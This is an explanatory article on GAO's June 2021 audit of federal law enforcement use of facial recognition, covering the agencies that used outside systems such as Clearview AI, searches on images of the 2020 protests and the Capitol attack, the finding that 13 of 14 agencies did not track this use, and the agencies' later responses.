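# GAO's June 2021 report on federal law enforcement use of facial recognition

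## What did GAO set out to learn, and how did it do so?

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) found that 14 US federal agencies used outside facial recognition systems in criminal investigations. Thirteen of them had no mechanism to track which of these systems their employees used, so they could not fully assess the risks, including privacy risks and wrong matches.

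GAO audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO (2019) describes itself as an independent legislative-branch agency that examines how the government spends taxpayers' money and advises lawmakers and agency heads. Congress requests or mandates almost all of GAO's work but, by GAO's account, lets its auditors choose their methods and reach their own conclusions.

GAO can recommend changes to an agency but cannot order them. It sends the agency a draft, and the agency concurs, concurs in part or disagrees. GAO then posts the status of each recommendation on its website, and closes a recommendation when the agency has implemented it or when it no longer applies. According to Biometric Update's *FBI not following GAO recommendations for face biometrics*, GAO reported in November 2018 that agencies had implemented 77 percent of the recommendations it had made four years earlier.

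Whether GAO's recommendations are implemented depends a lot on the agency. The Justice Department disagreed with three of the six recommendations in GAO's *FACE Recognition Technology* (2016), a review of the FBI, yet GAO eventually closed all six as implemented. GAO's *Facial Recognition* (2020) recommended that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) plan how to meet its own target of photographing 97 percent of air travelers leaving the country. CBP agreed but later dropped the target, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

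### How a face search works

A search begins with a probe photo, which is a photo or video still, usually of someone the investigator cannot identify. Software converts the probe photo into a template, a mathematical representation of the photo. A matching algorithm then compares that template with the template of another photo and calculates how similar the two are.

The next step depends on the kind of search. Verification, or one-to-one search, makes a single comparison to confirm that a person is who he or she claims to be, as when a smartphone unlocks for its owner's face. Identification, or one-to-many search, compares the probe photo with a gallery of photos of many people and returns possible matches.

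The FBI's main system, the Next Generation Identification Interstate Photo System, is typical of the second kind. The FBI told GAO that the system held about 42.8 million photos in March 2020. A user uploads a probe photo, chooses how many candidates to see, from two to 50, and gets back a ranked list. When an FBI agent requests a search through FACE Services, the bureau's own face-search unit, analysts review the candidates by eye and pass on at most two, according to GAO's 2016 description. The agent receives an investigative lead, a possible match that investigators must confirm with other evidence.

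A search can go wrong in two ways. In a false positive, the technology matches photos of two different people, which can turn an innocent person into a lead. In a false negative, it fails to match two photos of the same person, which can hide the person the police are looking for. Blurred or badly lit photos and weak software can cause either error. When a search returns a ranked list of 50 photos, most will normally show somebody else even if the search has worked, so much depends on the person who reads the list.

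Accuracy also varies by algorithm. GAO cites a December 2019 report by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement laboratory, which tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms. The institute found that accuracy differed widely by race, ethnicity or country of origin, and also by gender and age. For a few of the one-to-many algorithms, it detected no difference in false positives between groups.

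### Searching someone else's system

An agency can search a facial recognition system it does not own. An officer may log in to the system with an account and run the search, or send the probe photo to the owner and ask the owner to run it. GAO calls these direct and indirect access in a second 2021 survey, *Facial Recognition Technology: Current and Planned Uses by Federal Agencies*. The FBI's FACE Services relied mostly on indirect access. In fiscal year 2020, it could log in to one state's system and had to ask the owners of 20 others to run its searches.

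GAO's June report counted an agency as using another government entity's system whether its staff searched the system themselves or asked that entity to run the search. With companies, use meant submitting photos to the provider for a search. An agency whose officers ask a state police analyst to run a search may have no contract, account or login of its own that shows this use.

The audit focuses on non-federal systems, which belong to a state, local, tribal or territorial government, a company, or a nonprofit. A system run by a company or nonprofit is called a facial recognition service if users submit photos to it.

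Clearview AI is the best known of these services in the audit. The company told GAO that its system then held roughly 3 billion publicly available photos from the internet. An officer with an account uploads a photo of an unknown person from a computer or smartphone, and the system returns photos that may show the same person, with links to the sites they came from, such as Facebook. According to the company, the system is only for investigating past crimes, not for real-time surveillance, and police should treat its results only as leads. Some of the surveyed agencies had used it only on a free trial.

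### Whom GAO asked, and what

Six members of Congress requested the audit: Representatives Jerrold Nadler and Carolyn Maloney, who then chaired the House committees on the Judiciary and on Oversight and Reform, and Senators Cory Booker, Christopher Coons, Edward Markey and Ron Wyden. From August 2019 to April 2021, GAO examined which federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers owned or used facial recognition, what they used it for, and to what extent they tracked their employees' use of non-federal systems.

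For its third question, GAO asked whether an agency had a tracking mechanism, meaning a standing procedure for knowing which non-federal systems its employees use. GAO did not ask whether the agency logged every search, so an agency could in principle have such a mechanism and still not know how many searches its staff had run.

GAO based its list of agencies on a 2016 census by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the Justice Department's statistical office. The bureau contacted 86 agencies whose full-time officers could make federal arrests and carry firearms on duty, and obtained figures for 83 (Brooks, 2019, *Federal Law Enforcement Officers, 2016*). Of the 83, 41 were offices of inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies. GAO excluded them after the inspectors general's joint council said it was unaware of any that used facial recognition.

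GAO describes its 42 agencies as 42 of the 86, which is nearly right. Brooks's tables also contain 42 agencies without the inspectors general, but the two lists differ by one agency. GAO leaves out the Supreme Court's police force, without explanation, and includes the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), the airport screening agency, which the census had omitted for reasons of sensitivity. Neither list includes the military services or the Central Intelligence Agency.

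Leaving out the inspectors general looks a little less safe in hindsight. GAO learned in its second survey that the health department's inspector general began a pilot of Clearview AI in September 2020, while GAO was still collecting questionnaires for the first survey. The pilot began after the period the first survey covered, so it does not prove the council wrong.

GAO tested the questionnaire on three agencies in different departments, revised it, and emailed it to all 42 agencies from April through November 2020. Each agency's audit liaison passed it to the people who knew the subject, and the answers covered the whole organization, including contractors. GAO defined facial recognition broadly, including verification as well as identification, and excluded only technology used solely to log an agency's own staff in to their computers and phones. Agencies that owned a system filled in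 an attachment about its purpose, status, number of photos and number of searches each year.

All 42 agencies replied, so the totals have no sampling error, but their accuracy is limited by what each agency knew about its own staff. GAO checked the replies for gaps and contradictions and sent some back. It interviewed the 20 agencies that reported owning or using facial recognition technology, or sent them further written questions, and asked for documents such as system descriptions and privacy impact assessments (written analyses of how a system handles personal information, the risks involved and how the agency reduces them). It also searched government contracting data, agency websites and privacy documents for systems that agencies might have left out. Those searches would be more likely to find purchases than informal requests to state police forces.

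To answer the question about tracking, GAO followed up with officials at 14 agencies, asking how they gathered information on the non-federal systems in use. Fifteen agencies had reported using such systems, but GAO excluded the federal probation and pretrial office because it did not use facial recognition for criminal investigations. This probably explains why GAO's web summary of the June report gives 15 users of non-federal systems and its July 2021 testimony gives 14. The auditors then compared the answers with the federal government's internal control standards, under which managers should identify and respond to risks, design controls to deal with them, and monitor whether the controls work.

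### Four time windows

The findings do not all cover the same period because GAO asked about four different ones. It put the last two questions only to agencies that had already reported operating a system or using someone else's, except the Federal Bureau of Prisons, whose system only controls entry to secure rooms.

| Subject | Period | Agencies asked |
|---|---|---|
| Owning a system, including one in development | January 2015 to March 2020 | 42 |
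| Using another body's system | April 2018 to March 2020 | 42 |
| Searches on images of the 2020 unrest, riots or protests | May to August 2020 | 17 |
| Searches on images of the Capitol attack | January 6 to 22, 2021 | 17 |

When GAO sent the questionnaire, March 2020 was the last full month for which agencies had information. GAO asked about ownership over five years to identify systems that agencies had recently developed but never put into operation, and to see trends in the number of searches.

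GAO asked about the use of other organizations' systems over only two years. It had shortened the period because some agencies testing the questionnaire said they could not guarantee accurate answers. They did not track this use, and some employees and contractors had to answer from memory. The shorter period gave people less to remember, but it also makes the number of agencies that owned systems hard to compare with the number that used others' systems. For example, an agency that bought a system in 2016 and soon abandoned it is counted as an owner, but an agency that stopped searching a state's system that year is not counted as a user.

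### The version the public can read

GAO produced two versions of the report, using the same questions and method for both. It issued the first on April 28, 2021, as a sensitive document because some agencies judged that parts of it needed protection from disclosure. GAO then worked with those agencies until June on a public version, dated June 3 and released on June 29.

The public version omits some information about the systems that agencies own. It identifies the agencies that reported using Clearview AI, but not how much agencies used it or Vigilant Solutions, another commercial service.

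### GAO's other reports on facial recognition

The June 2021 report followed two closely related GAO reports. The 2016 report covered only the FBI and recommended, among other things, that the FBI determine whether its partners' facial recognition systems were accurate enough to support investigations. The 2020 report examined how CBP and TSA used facial recognition to check travelers' identities at airports and borders.

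People most often confuse the June report with a survey GAO published on August 24, 2021, which has the same main title. For the August survey, GAO asked 24 large departments and agencies about all their uses of facial recognition in fiscal year 2020. The survey included inspectors general and counted unlocking work phones, which was the most common use. GAO also took one answer per department, so the Justice Department responded once in August, while five of its agencies responded separately in June. Eighteen of the 24 reported using the technology, but that figure should not be used in place of June's 20 of 42.

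## Which agencies used facial recognition, and for what?

Of the 42 agencies, 20 reported that they owned a facial recognition system or used another organization's. Three only owned a system, 12 only used another organization's, and five did both. The 20 agencies employed roughly 120,000 law enforcement officers in 2016, according to GAO.

GAO's main finding, about tracking, concerns only 14 of these agencies. The table shows how the number shrinks from 42 to 14.

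| Agencies | What they reported | Who drops out at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | Answered the questionnaire | |
| 20 | Owned a system or used another body's | 22 agencies that did neither |
| 17 | Used another body's system | Federal Bureau of Prisons, Veterans Affairs (VA) Police Service, NASA's Office of Protective Services |
| 15 | Used a non-federal system | Pentagon Force Protection Agency, TSA |
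| 14 | Used a non-federal system, and used facial recognition in criminal investigations | US Probation and Pretrial Services |

The Pentagon Force Protection Agency occasionally asked a military intelligence center to run searches, and TSA was testing a CBP system that checks travelers' identities. Both used only other federal agencies' systems. The probation office used a company's product, but only to check the identity of people under court supervision.

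Fifteen agencies used non-federal systems, and a slightly different group of 15 used systems belonging to other federal bodies. The second group includes TSA and the Pentagon agency in place of the Park Police and the probation office. The 14 agencies that used state or local systems are the same 14 that used facial recognition in criminal investigations.

Some press accounts muddled the counts. Defense One's *20 Federal Agencies Used Face-Recognition Tech in 2019-20* reported that 13 of 42 agencies did not fully know which outside tools their staff used. GAO examined tracking at only 14 agencies, so the right figure is 13 of 14. The headline is also inaccurate, because the 20 include agencies that had owned a system at some point since 2015 but never put it into operation. Reason's *Federal Law Enforcement Is Running Roughshod Over Facial Recognition Privacy, Says GAO* said 12 agencies used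 "outside suppliers", which sounds like companies, but four of the 12 had reported using only government systems.

### Whose systems, and how many photos

The eight agencies that owned facial recognition systems reported 17 of them, and the VA police were buying two more. Only four of the 19 were in operation at the end of March 2020: the FBI's Next Generation Identification Interstate Photo System, two CBP systems, and a system that controls entry to computer rooms in federal prisons.

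Many of the rest were trials, or features that nobody used. The FBI had bought a camera to take license and passport photos for undercover operations, but says it never used the facial recognition software that came with it. The Pentagon agency tested one system once, on four employees. NASA tried a product at a kiosk for staff who had forgotten their badges and decided it cost too much. The number of agencies that owned systems is therefore a poor guide to how many could use their own to search for a suspect.

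Using another organization's system was far more common than owning one. Fifteen agencies used another federal body's system, and 14 used a state or local one. Ten used Clearview AI and five used Vigilant Solutions, in some cases only on a free trial. Five used other private products, such as Amazon Rekognition. These counts overlap, and nine agencies used all three kinds of system (federal, state or local, and private).

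Some federal agencies used state agencies' facial recognition for ordinary identification work. Criminal investigators at the Food and Drug Administration used the system of Georgia's driver's license agency to verify the identity of a suspect who had been using a stolen one. The US Park Police asked a state agency to help identify a dead person found in a park, and the state agency ran the search on its free trial of a private service.

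Borrowing also gave agencies access to much larger galleries. The system owners gave GAO these figures, which date from 2020:

| System | Owner | Photos | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Targeting System | CBP | 15.5 million | Passport, visa and border photos, mugshots |
| Automated Biometric Identification System (ABIS) | Defense Department | 22.8 million | Known or suspected threats, people seeking access to bases abroad |
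| Next Generation Identification Interstate Photo System | FBI | 42.8 million | Mugshots |
| Integrated Biometric System | State Department | 465 million | Passport and visa photos, terrorist watchlist photos |
| Automated Biometric Identification System (IDENT) | Department of Homeland Security | 836 million | Visa, passport and border photos, mugshots |
| Clearview AI | Clearview AI | About 3 billion | Publicly available photos from the internet |

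IDENT held about 20 times as many photos as the FBI's system, and Clearview AI about 70 times as many. These are counts of photos, not people, and one person can appear many times in a gallery. The same photo can also be in several galleries, and some owners gave GAO only estimates.

A search can return only people who are in the gallery, so a gallery's contents matter as much as its size. A search of the FBI's mugshots returns people whom police have booked. A search of IDENT can return someone who once applied for a visa, and a search of Clearview AI can return almost anyone with a photo online. Access to the federal galleries also varies. For example, only State Department officials can run face searches on passport photos, although the FBI can request a search and receive limited results.

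The FBI's system handled 232,915 searches from 2015 through 2019, or about 47,000 a year. The total includes searches by CBP and agencies in at least 15 states as well as the FBI's own.

Six of the 20 agencies did not use facial recognition in criminal investigations, and some of the other 14 also used it for other purposes. The other uses GAO lists include checking travelers at airports and borders, and a smartphone app that people on probation could use during the pandemic instead of meeting face to face. The Secret Service tested whether cameras around the White House could identify 23 volunteer employees, then dropped the idea. The VA police hoped to use the technology to find missing patients and get alerts when previously disruptive visitors arrived.

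### Searches after the 2020 protests

A Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on May 25, 2020, and protests followed across the country, some of them violent. GAO later asked the 17 agencies that used other organizations' systems whether they had run searches on images of the unrest between May and August, and six said they had.

| Agency | Whose system | Suspected offense |
|---|---|---|
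| Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) | Another law enforcement body's, which GAO does not name | Not specified |
| US Capitol Police | The police department of Montgomery County, Maryland, ran the searches | Threatening a member of Congress and the member's spouse outside the White House |
| FBI | Its own photo system | Not specified; the FBI had asked the public for images of criminal activity |
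| US Marshals Service | A private service, which GAO does not name | Not specified |
| US Park Police | A regional system, through the Maryland National Capital Park Police | Assaulting an officer |
| US Postal Inspection Service | Clearview AI | Damaging postal property, stealing and opening mail, burglary of postal buildings, arson |

All six agencies told GAO that the images showed people suspected of breaking the law, but only three named an offense. ATF and the Park Police each described a single search. GAO gives no number for the other four, so the FBI, for example, could have run a few searches or thousands.

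Of the six searches, only the Park Police's has a detailed public record. It used the National Capital Region Facial Recognition Investigative Leads System. The public first learned of the system from the Washington Post in November 2020, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy advocacy group (EPIC, 2020). By then, police had found a photo of the suspect on Twitter, run it through the system and arrested a man the system had returned as a possible match.

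GAO's account of the case ends with the charges, which were felony civil disorder and two counts of assault on a police officer. In July 2021, a month after GAO published its report, prosecutors asked the court to dismiss them, according to The Independent's *Prosecutors move to drop charges identified via facial recognition software*. They gave no reason, but they filed the motion days after the defense asked the judge to exclude the identification. The regional system closed that month, after Virginia restricted police use of facial recognition. It held photos of 1.4 million people, and police had used it more than 12,000 times since 2019.

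Clare Garvie, a researcher who advises defense lawyers on facial recognition, criticized the identification in an affidavit for the defense. The detective who compared the Twitter photo with the man's identity card photo already knew that the software had suggested him, which could have biased the detective toward agreeing. Garvie found little independent confirmation in the criminal complaint apart from a similar baseball cap in a backpack, and no sign that the police had shown eyewitnesses a photo lineup. This suggests that investigators may have treated a lead as something closer to an identification. None of it proves that the match was wrong, because the police may have had evidence that they left out of the complaint, and prosecutors can drop a case for many reasons.

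### Searches after the Capitol attack

GAO also asked the same 17 agencies whether they had run facial recognition searches related to the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol, up to January 22. Twelve said they had not, three said they had, and two said they could not answer because the information concerned ongoing investigations.

The Capitol Police used Clearview AI to generate leads and asked another federal agency to search its own system on their behalf. GAO's count of ten agencies that used Clearview AI excludes them because it stops in March 2020. CBP searched its Automated Targeting System, and the State Department's Bureau of Diplomatic Security searched the department's Integrated Biometric System, each at the request of another federal agency. All three agencies told GAO that the searches supported criminal investigations, but GAO lists no specific offenses.

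GAO does not name the agencies that made these requests. The Capitol Police may have made one or both. If so, two of the three agencies' answers partly describe the same searches.

The count of three agencies that searched for suspects in the attack is very likely too low. It leaves out the FBI, which was leading much of the investigation. Michigan Public (2021) found that documents in at least a dozen January 6 cases cited facial recognition, and in one case the FBI had used it to identify a man accused of assaulting a Capitol Police officer. The FBI may have been one of the two agencies that declined to answer, or it may have run its searches after January 22.

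In February 2021, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Capitol Attack and Law Enforcement Use of Facial Recognition Technology* described the extent of facial recognition's use on suspected Capitol rioters as unknown. The Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *January 6th* later reviewed the cases of 146 people who had pleaded guilty. Justice Department data documented facial recognition in three of the cases and tips from the public in 104. The project, which opposes police use of the technology, concluded that investigators do not need it. The count of three is probably a minimum, because investigators who confirm a lead by other means may have no reason to mention the search in the public record.

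### Did the agencies search for suspects or for protesters?

The agencies say they searched only for people suspected of crimes. Many readers thought the searches were broader. The Hill's *Six federal agencies used facial recognition software to ID George Floyd protesters*, for example, quotes the agencies' assurance in the article but omits it from the headline.

Civil liberties groups objected to the searches. Albert Fox Cahn, who directed the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, told Reason that the six agencies had "targeted facial recognition at BLM protesters" and that police should not use surveillance "to punish dissent". He called for a full ban. EPIC's *GAO Finds Widespread Use of Facial Recognition Without Adequate Privacy Protections* (2021) noted that EPIC and more than 40 other groups had recently called for a ban on law enforcement use.

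One disagreement is over whether any agency searched for people who had merely protested. GAO found no evidence that any did, but it relied on the agencies' own descriptions. GAO does not report having examined the probe photos or the case files, and it published no figures on how many people the agencies searched for or how many of them prosecutors charged. "Suspected of violating the law" is also a loose standard that could cover anything from breaking a curfew to arson.

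The agencies' assurances are even weaker for searches on non-federal systems. At least four of the six had used such systems on protest images, and none of the six had a way to track which ones their employees used, so an agency's headquarters could report every search it knew of and still miss some.

The other disagreement is about principle. If people expect the police to search photos of a protest, some may stay home, even if every search is for a real suspect. Supporters of the searches can reply that a nearby demonstration does not make it harder to lawfully investigate an assault or an arson. No audit of this kind could settle this disagreement. Clear rules on when an agency may search images of a protest would narrow it. But GAO's *Facial Recognition Services* (2023) found that some of the seven agencies it reviewed, which included ATF, the FBI and the Marshals Service, had no facial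 recognition policies aimed at protecting civil rights and civil liberties.

The USPS Office of Inspector General's *U.S. Postal Inspection Service's Online Analytical Support Activities* (2022) provides a partial outside check on one of the six agencies. It examined 434 requests that postal inspectors had sent to the service's online analysts, whose work included facial recognition searches. In 122 of the requests, the auditors found no documented link to the mail, postal crimes or postal security, which the service needs before it can act. Fourteen requests for facial recognition gave no reason. The auditors also reviewed 70 reports by the analysts on threats unrelated to specific investigations, and found 17 about protest activity that identified no postal link.

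The Postal Inspection Service rejected the overall conclusion and said it had acted within its legal authority, according to Bloomberg Law's *Postal Service Social Media Tracking Tests Crime Unit's Power*. Managers gave the auditors reasonable explanations for most of the undocumented requests, but no records to support them. The audit does not link the 14 unexplained facial recognition requests to protests, so it does not contradict what the service told GAO about its searches in 2020. But an auditor could not have determined from the service's forms for those 14 requests whether the person in the photo was a suspect.

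## Why did 13 of 14 agencies not know which systems their employees used?

Thirteen of the 14 agencies lacked complete, up-to-date information on which non-federal systems their employees and contractors used. GAO meant that these agencies lacked ongoing knowledge of the systems in use, so an agency that knew its staff used one state's system could still be among the 13. GAO's summary page says more loosely that only one agency "has awareness" of the systems in use, which sounds as if the other 13 knew nothing.

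The 13 were ATF, the Bureau of Diplomatic Security, the Capitol Police, CBP, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), the FBI, the Fish and Wildlife Service, the Food and Drug Administration's criminal investigators, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) Criminal Investigation Division, the Marshals Service, the Park Police, the Postal Inspection Service and the Secret Service. The exception was Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

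GAO describes how two agencies, which it does not name, answered its questions about their use of facial recognition. Officials at one had to poll its field divisions because the agency kept no record. The field staff answered from memory, and the officials warned GAO that they could not promise a comprehensive answer. The other agency first told GAO that its employees did not use non-federal systems. It then polled them and learned that they had used one to run more than 1,000 searches.

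The Postal Service and the Treasury Department qualified the finding when they saw the draft. The Postal Service said it already tracked some non-federal systems and needed a mechanism only for the rest, which is compatible with what GAO found. Treasury's reply is harder to reconcile with the finding. The department accepted the recommendations but said the IRS division already had mechanisms "capable of tracking" these systems, although the division had told GAO during the audit that it did not track them.

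### Whose job was it?

The IRS division told GAO it did not track the systems because it did not own them. The Postal Inspection Service said a system's owner was responsible for governing its use.

The owner of a system controls the accounts and is best placed to log the searches, but it can see only what happens on its own system. A state police force cannot tell the IRS which other systems IRS agents use, and only the IRS can compile the whole list. Owners also do not always keep good records. GAO found in 2023 that Marinus Analytics, a company whose service the FBI and CBP used, had not counted the two agencies' face searches.

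The 13 agencies probably did not know because no one had been assigned to track which systems employees used. Tracking does not seem to have been too difficult. Seven of the agencies told GAO that a tracking mechanism was feasible or raised no specific concerns about one, and the other six did not comment.

### Free trials

A free trial may not leave the records that a software purchase normally does, such as a spending approval and a signed contract. Ten agencies told GAO they had used a facial recognition service on a free trial. The Postal Inspection Service's trial of Vigilant Solutions lasted about ten months in 2017.

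Clearview AI marketed trials of its software directly to individual officers, hoping that they would persuade their departments to buy it, according to a BuzzFeed News investigation published in April 2021. The investigation drew on leaked company data and more than 140 public records requests. Most trials allowed unlimited searches for 30 days. From summer 2019 to February 2020, any officer could sign up without a superior's approval, and the company encouraged new users to try the software on friends and family. The company began requiring a superior's approval only after March 2020.

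Managers often did not know that their staff were using the service. Officials at 34 public bodies told BuzzFeed News that they had found employees using it without approval, and 69 bodies first denied any use and then discovered some. A police captain in Chula Vista, California, insisted that officers "can't sign up for something like that on their own", but when he checked, he found that a few had.

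The same thing happened in federal agencies. For its 2023 report, GAO learned of trial accounts on Clearview AI at three of the 13:

- Secret Service staff used them from April 2019 to April 2020.
- DEA staff in at least 37 field offices used them from August 2019 to August 2021.
- One ATF field division used them from March to May 2022.

In each case, headquarters officials, including those responsible for privacy, told GAO they had been unaware of the trials. The three agencies together ran about 7,700 searches on facial recognition services between October 2019 and March 2022.

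GAO's June 2021 report lists all three agencies as users of Clearview AI, so each had found at least some use by then. The DEA's trials nevertheless continued until August, when the agency asked the company to close the accounts. ATF's 2022 trial began about nine months after GAO recommended that ATF track such systems and the Justice Department agreed. Answering a survey tells an agency only what its staff have already done, so it needs a standing procedure to notice new trials. Utah's legislature instead passed a bill in early 2021 that banned state agencies from accepting such free trials, according to BuzzFeed News.

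Free trials cannot explain all 13 cases, because four of the agencies (the Capitol Police, the Fish and Wildlife Service, and the investigators at the IRS and the Food and Drug Administration) reported using only government systems from April 2018 to March 2020, the period the survey covered. At these agencies, the more likely problem is informal requests to state or local police, which can also leave no record at headquarters.

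### The one exception

GAO counts ICE as having a tracking mechanism, but ICE was still putting it in place. In November 2020, ICE officials told GAO that they were drawing up a list of approved facial recognition technologies and would provide log-in sheets so that supervisors could monitor use. In an emergency, staff could use a system that ICE had not reviewed if a supervisor approved, but they could never use one that ICE had rejected. The procedure applied only to Homeland Security Investigations, the one part of ICE that used the technology.

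ICE therefore seems to have had no working mechanism during those two years. A stricter auditor might have written 14 of 14.

ICE put the procedure into force with a January 2021 memo to its investigators (ICE, 2021). Investigators may send probe photos only to services that a technical unit has approved. If they use another service in an emergency, a supervisor must approve the use beforehand where possible, and the unit must review it afterward. If staff follow the procedure, it tracks every service they use, because each one is either already approved or goes to the unit for review.

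The log sheets could show ICE how its staff used commercial services, which is more than GAO's question required. For each use, staff record the service's name, the date, the case number, the number of probe photos and the results, according to training material that GAO later reviewed.

ICE had also assessed 13 privacy risks in a May 2020 privacy impact assessment, which described all but two as eased, according to Fronteras Desk's *Feds Publish Report On Facial Recognition Tech And Privacy* (2020). One of the two was that officials could not ensure that companies told people their biometric information might be used in face matching. Other risks included staff abusing the services or relying on poor photos, according to FCW's *Privacy report outlines scope, limitations of ICE facial recognition* (2020). Under the assessment, a lead is "never the sole basis" for probable cause, but EPIC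 (2020) noted that ICE was still developing its training.

The procedure had gaps in practice. ICE had begun using Clearview AI in June 2019, 11 months before it finished the assessment. ICE told GAO it planned to make sure system owners kept none of its probe photos. Its initial privacy review stated that Clearview AI deleted the photos immediately after a search, but GAO found in 2023 that the company kept them for audits, as ICE's contract provided. GAO also found that 15 of the 106 investigators who used Clearview AI between March 2021 and March 2022 had searched before completing the required training. Those 15 ran 569 of the 2,689 searches.

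### From missing records to unassessed risks

Poor record-keeping matters to GAO because managers cannot assess the risks of a system if they do not know that their staff use it. Under the internal control standards, managers should identify risks. GAO concluded that the 13 agencies could not "fully assess" the risks of non-federal systems, since they could assess only the systems they knew about.

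Some of the risks are legal. The Privacy Act of 1974 limits how agencies collect, use and disclose the personal information in their records, including in systems that contractors or others run on the government's behalf. The E-Government Act of 2002 and White House budget office policy also require a privacy assessment when an agency procures from an outside source any technology that handles personal information. Budget office officials said that source can be a company or a state or local government.

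GAO did not find that any of the 13 agencies had broken these laws, but it argued that agencies may fail to comply if they have not checked whether the laws apply. Checking takes some judgment because it is debatable, for instance, whether a state police force that runs one search as a favor is operating its system on the federal government's behalf, or whether accepting a free trial counts as procurement. GAO did not settle either question in June 2021, but in 2023 it treated free trials at Homeland Security and Justice Department agencies as subject to those departments' own rules on initial privacy reviews.

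Sending a probe photo outside the agency creates other risks. The system's owner could share a suspect's photo and expose an investigation, or hackers could steal the data. People can't change their faces as they would a stolen password. GAO gives no example of either happening to a federal agency's probe photo, and its warning of a "reputational catastrophe" that could hamper an agency for years is speculative. But the worry about leaks is reasonable, because someone gave BuzzFeed News data on which public bodies had searched Clearview AI and how often.

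The last risk is inaccuracy. GAO's main evidence was *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), in which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 algorithms. Because accuracy varies widely between algorithms, an agency needs to know which system an employee used before it can look for test results on that system's algorithm. More recent NIST slides by Grother, with results to 2026, show "broad durable gains" in accuracy but list the use of outdated algorithms as a risk. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, with a table updated in March 2025, still tracks how error rates vary by age, sex and race.

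### Did five agencies miss their own use of Clearview AI?

Shortly after GAO published the report, BuzzFeed News' *A Government Watchdog May Have Missed Clearview AI Use* compared it with the leaked company data. Five agencies that had reported no use of Clearview AI between April 2018 and March 2020 appeared in the data as users. BuzzFeed News had already asked them about it that spring.

| Agency | Searches in the leaked data | Outside systems it reported to GAO for that period | Reply to BuzzFeed News in spring 2021 |
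|---|---|---|---|
| Capitol Police | 51–100 | Federal, and state or local | None |
| IRS Criminal Investigation Division | 101–500 | Federal, and state or local | Aware that the data showed a small number of trial uses |
| Pentagon Force Protection Agency | 1–5 | Federal | Employees might have used or tested it |
| TSA | 101–500 | Federal | None |
| US Probation and Pretrial Services | 11–50 in each of three districts, more than 51 in a fourth | Another private product | The fourth district knew of no use; the other three did not reply |

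The IRS and the Pentagon agency did not respond when BuzzFeed News asked why they had given GAO a different answer. A GAO spokesperson did not explain the discrepancy either, but said the agencies had reported their own use and had several chances to update or confirm their answers before publication.

BuzzFeed News found misspelled names and organizations placed in the wrong state in the leaked data, which Clearview AI neither confirmed nor disputed. Some searches were only tests, and a listing does not prove that an agency used the tool, according to BuzzFeed News' *Your Local Police Department Might Have Used This Facial Recognition Tool*. Still, of the 1,803 public bodies in the data, 337 confirmed that their employees had tried or used the service, 210 denied it, and most did not answer. The remaining denials should not be given too much weight, because 69 bodies had to withdraw theirs.

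GAO's count included free trials and use by any employee or contractor, so differences in definition do not explain the gap. The leaked data covers 2018 to February 2020, almost entirely within GAO's period. An employee who once tested the app on a colleague's face might not have thought to mention it, but that is a failure of memory or record-keeping.

If the data is right about all five, 15 of the surveyed agencies had used Clearview AI, rather than 10. The 13-of-14 finding would barely change, because two of the five, the Capitol Police and the IRS division, are already among the 13. The other three would join the group only if their staff had used Clearview AI for criminal investigations, which the published search totals cannot show.

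The discrepancy makes GAO's counts of users less reliable, but it supports the finding that 13 agencies did not know which systems their employees used. The IRS is the clearest example. The Treasury Department claimed that the IRS division could track these systems, yet the division's survey answer left out trials that an IRS spokesperson acknowledged seeing in the data.

Poor tracking does not excuse every omission. The IRS knew about the data in April 2021, two months before the public report came out, but GAO's table still shows the division using no private service. GAO could also have checked agencies' answers with an outside source. It sent Clearview AI a draft for comment but does not report asking the company which federal agencies had accounts. Clearview might well have refused, since it declined to answer more than 50 detailed questions from BuzzFeed News.

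Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project told BuzzFeed News that GAO's work was "not a full audit" and "not a true independent review". This is a largely fair criticism of the counts, and GAO itself acknowledges that it did not comprehensively assess the reliability of the agencies' data. It is a less fair criticism of the finding on tracking, because an agency has an obvious reason to understate its use of a controversial product but little reason to tell an auditor falsely that it does not track what its staff use.

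## What have the agencies done since?

GAO made the same two recommendations to each of the 13 agencies, 26 in all. It recommended that each agency set up a way to track the non-federal systems its employees use in investigations, and then assess the risks of those systems, including risks to privacy and accuracy. By August 2026, GAO had closed 21 of the recommendations, 17 as implemented and four as no longer valid. It rated two more as partly addressed and three as open.

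### How the agencies responded

Twelve agencies agreed with both recommendations. The Postal Service, which already tracked some systems, agreed only in part with the recommendation on tracking and promised to have a mechanism for tracking the rest by September 2021. GAO left that recommendation unchanged.

In a letter that GAO reprinted, the IRS explained why the Treasury Department thought the IRS division could already track these systems. The division's forensic laboratory would log any facial recognition request it carried out, and a technical unit monitored the software and systems that staff used on the division's network. GAO replied that the division had used other governments' systems and needed to track those as well. GAO had the better argument, because an agent who emails a photo to a state police analyst need not go through the laboratory, and the network tools would probably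 show only an email.

Several agencies missed their own deadlines. CBP planned to finish both tasks by the end of 2021, but issued its tracking directive in June 2022 and gave GAO a risk assessment in November 2024. The State Department told GAO in 2021 that the Bureau of Diplomatic Security's procedures were in final drafting and should take effect that fiscal year, but the bureau didn't issue its policy until August 2025.

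### Would tracking be enough?

Many critics wanted the searches to stop, so better records would not satisfy them. Advocacy groups called for a ban in 2021. In 2022, four Democratic members of Congress urged federal departments to stop using facial recognition immediately, according to *Interior to use facial recognition AI for missing and murdered persons* (Will, 2026). One of the four, Senator Edward Markey, had also requested GAO's audit. The lawmakers argued that the technology threatens marginalized communities in ways that "extend beyond the tools' inaccuracy issues", because the police already watch these communities more closely. If they are right, facial recognition would do harm even if it were perfectly accurate and agencies carefully tracked its use.

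In Marketplace's *Not even the government knows the full extent* (2021), the interviewer noted that the recommendations were about using facial recognition better, and asked Gretta Goodwin, the GAO director in charge of the audit, whether it was too late to question using it at all. "I won't say the ship has sailed," Goodwin replied, but she said the recommendations would help agencies that do use the technology to understand how they use it, comply with privacy laws and choose accurate enough systems.

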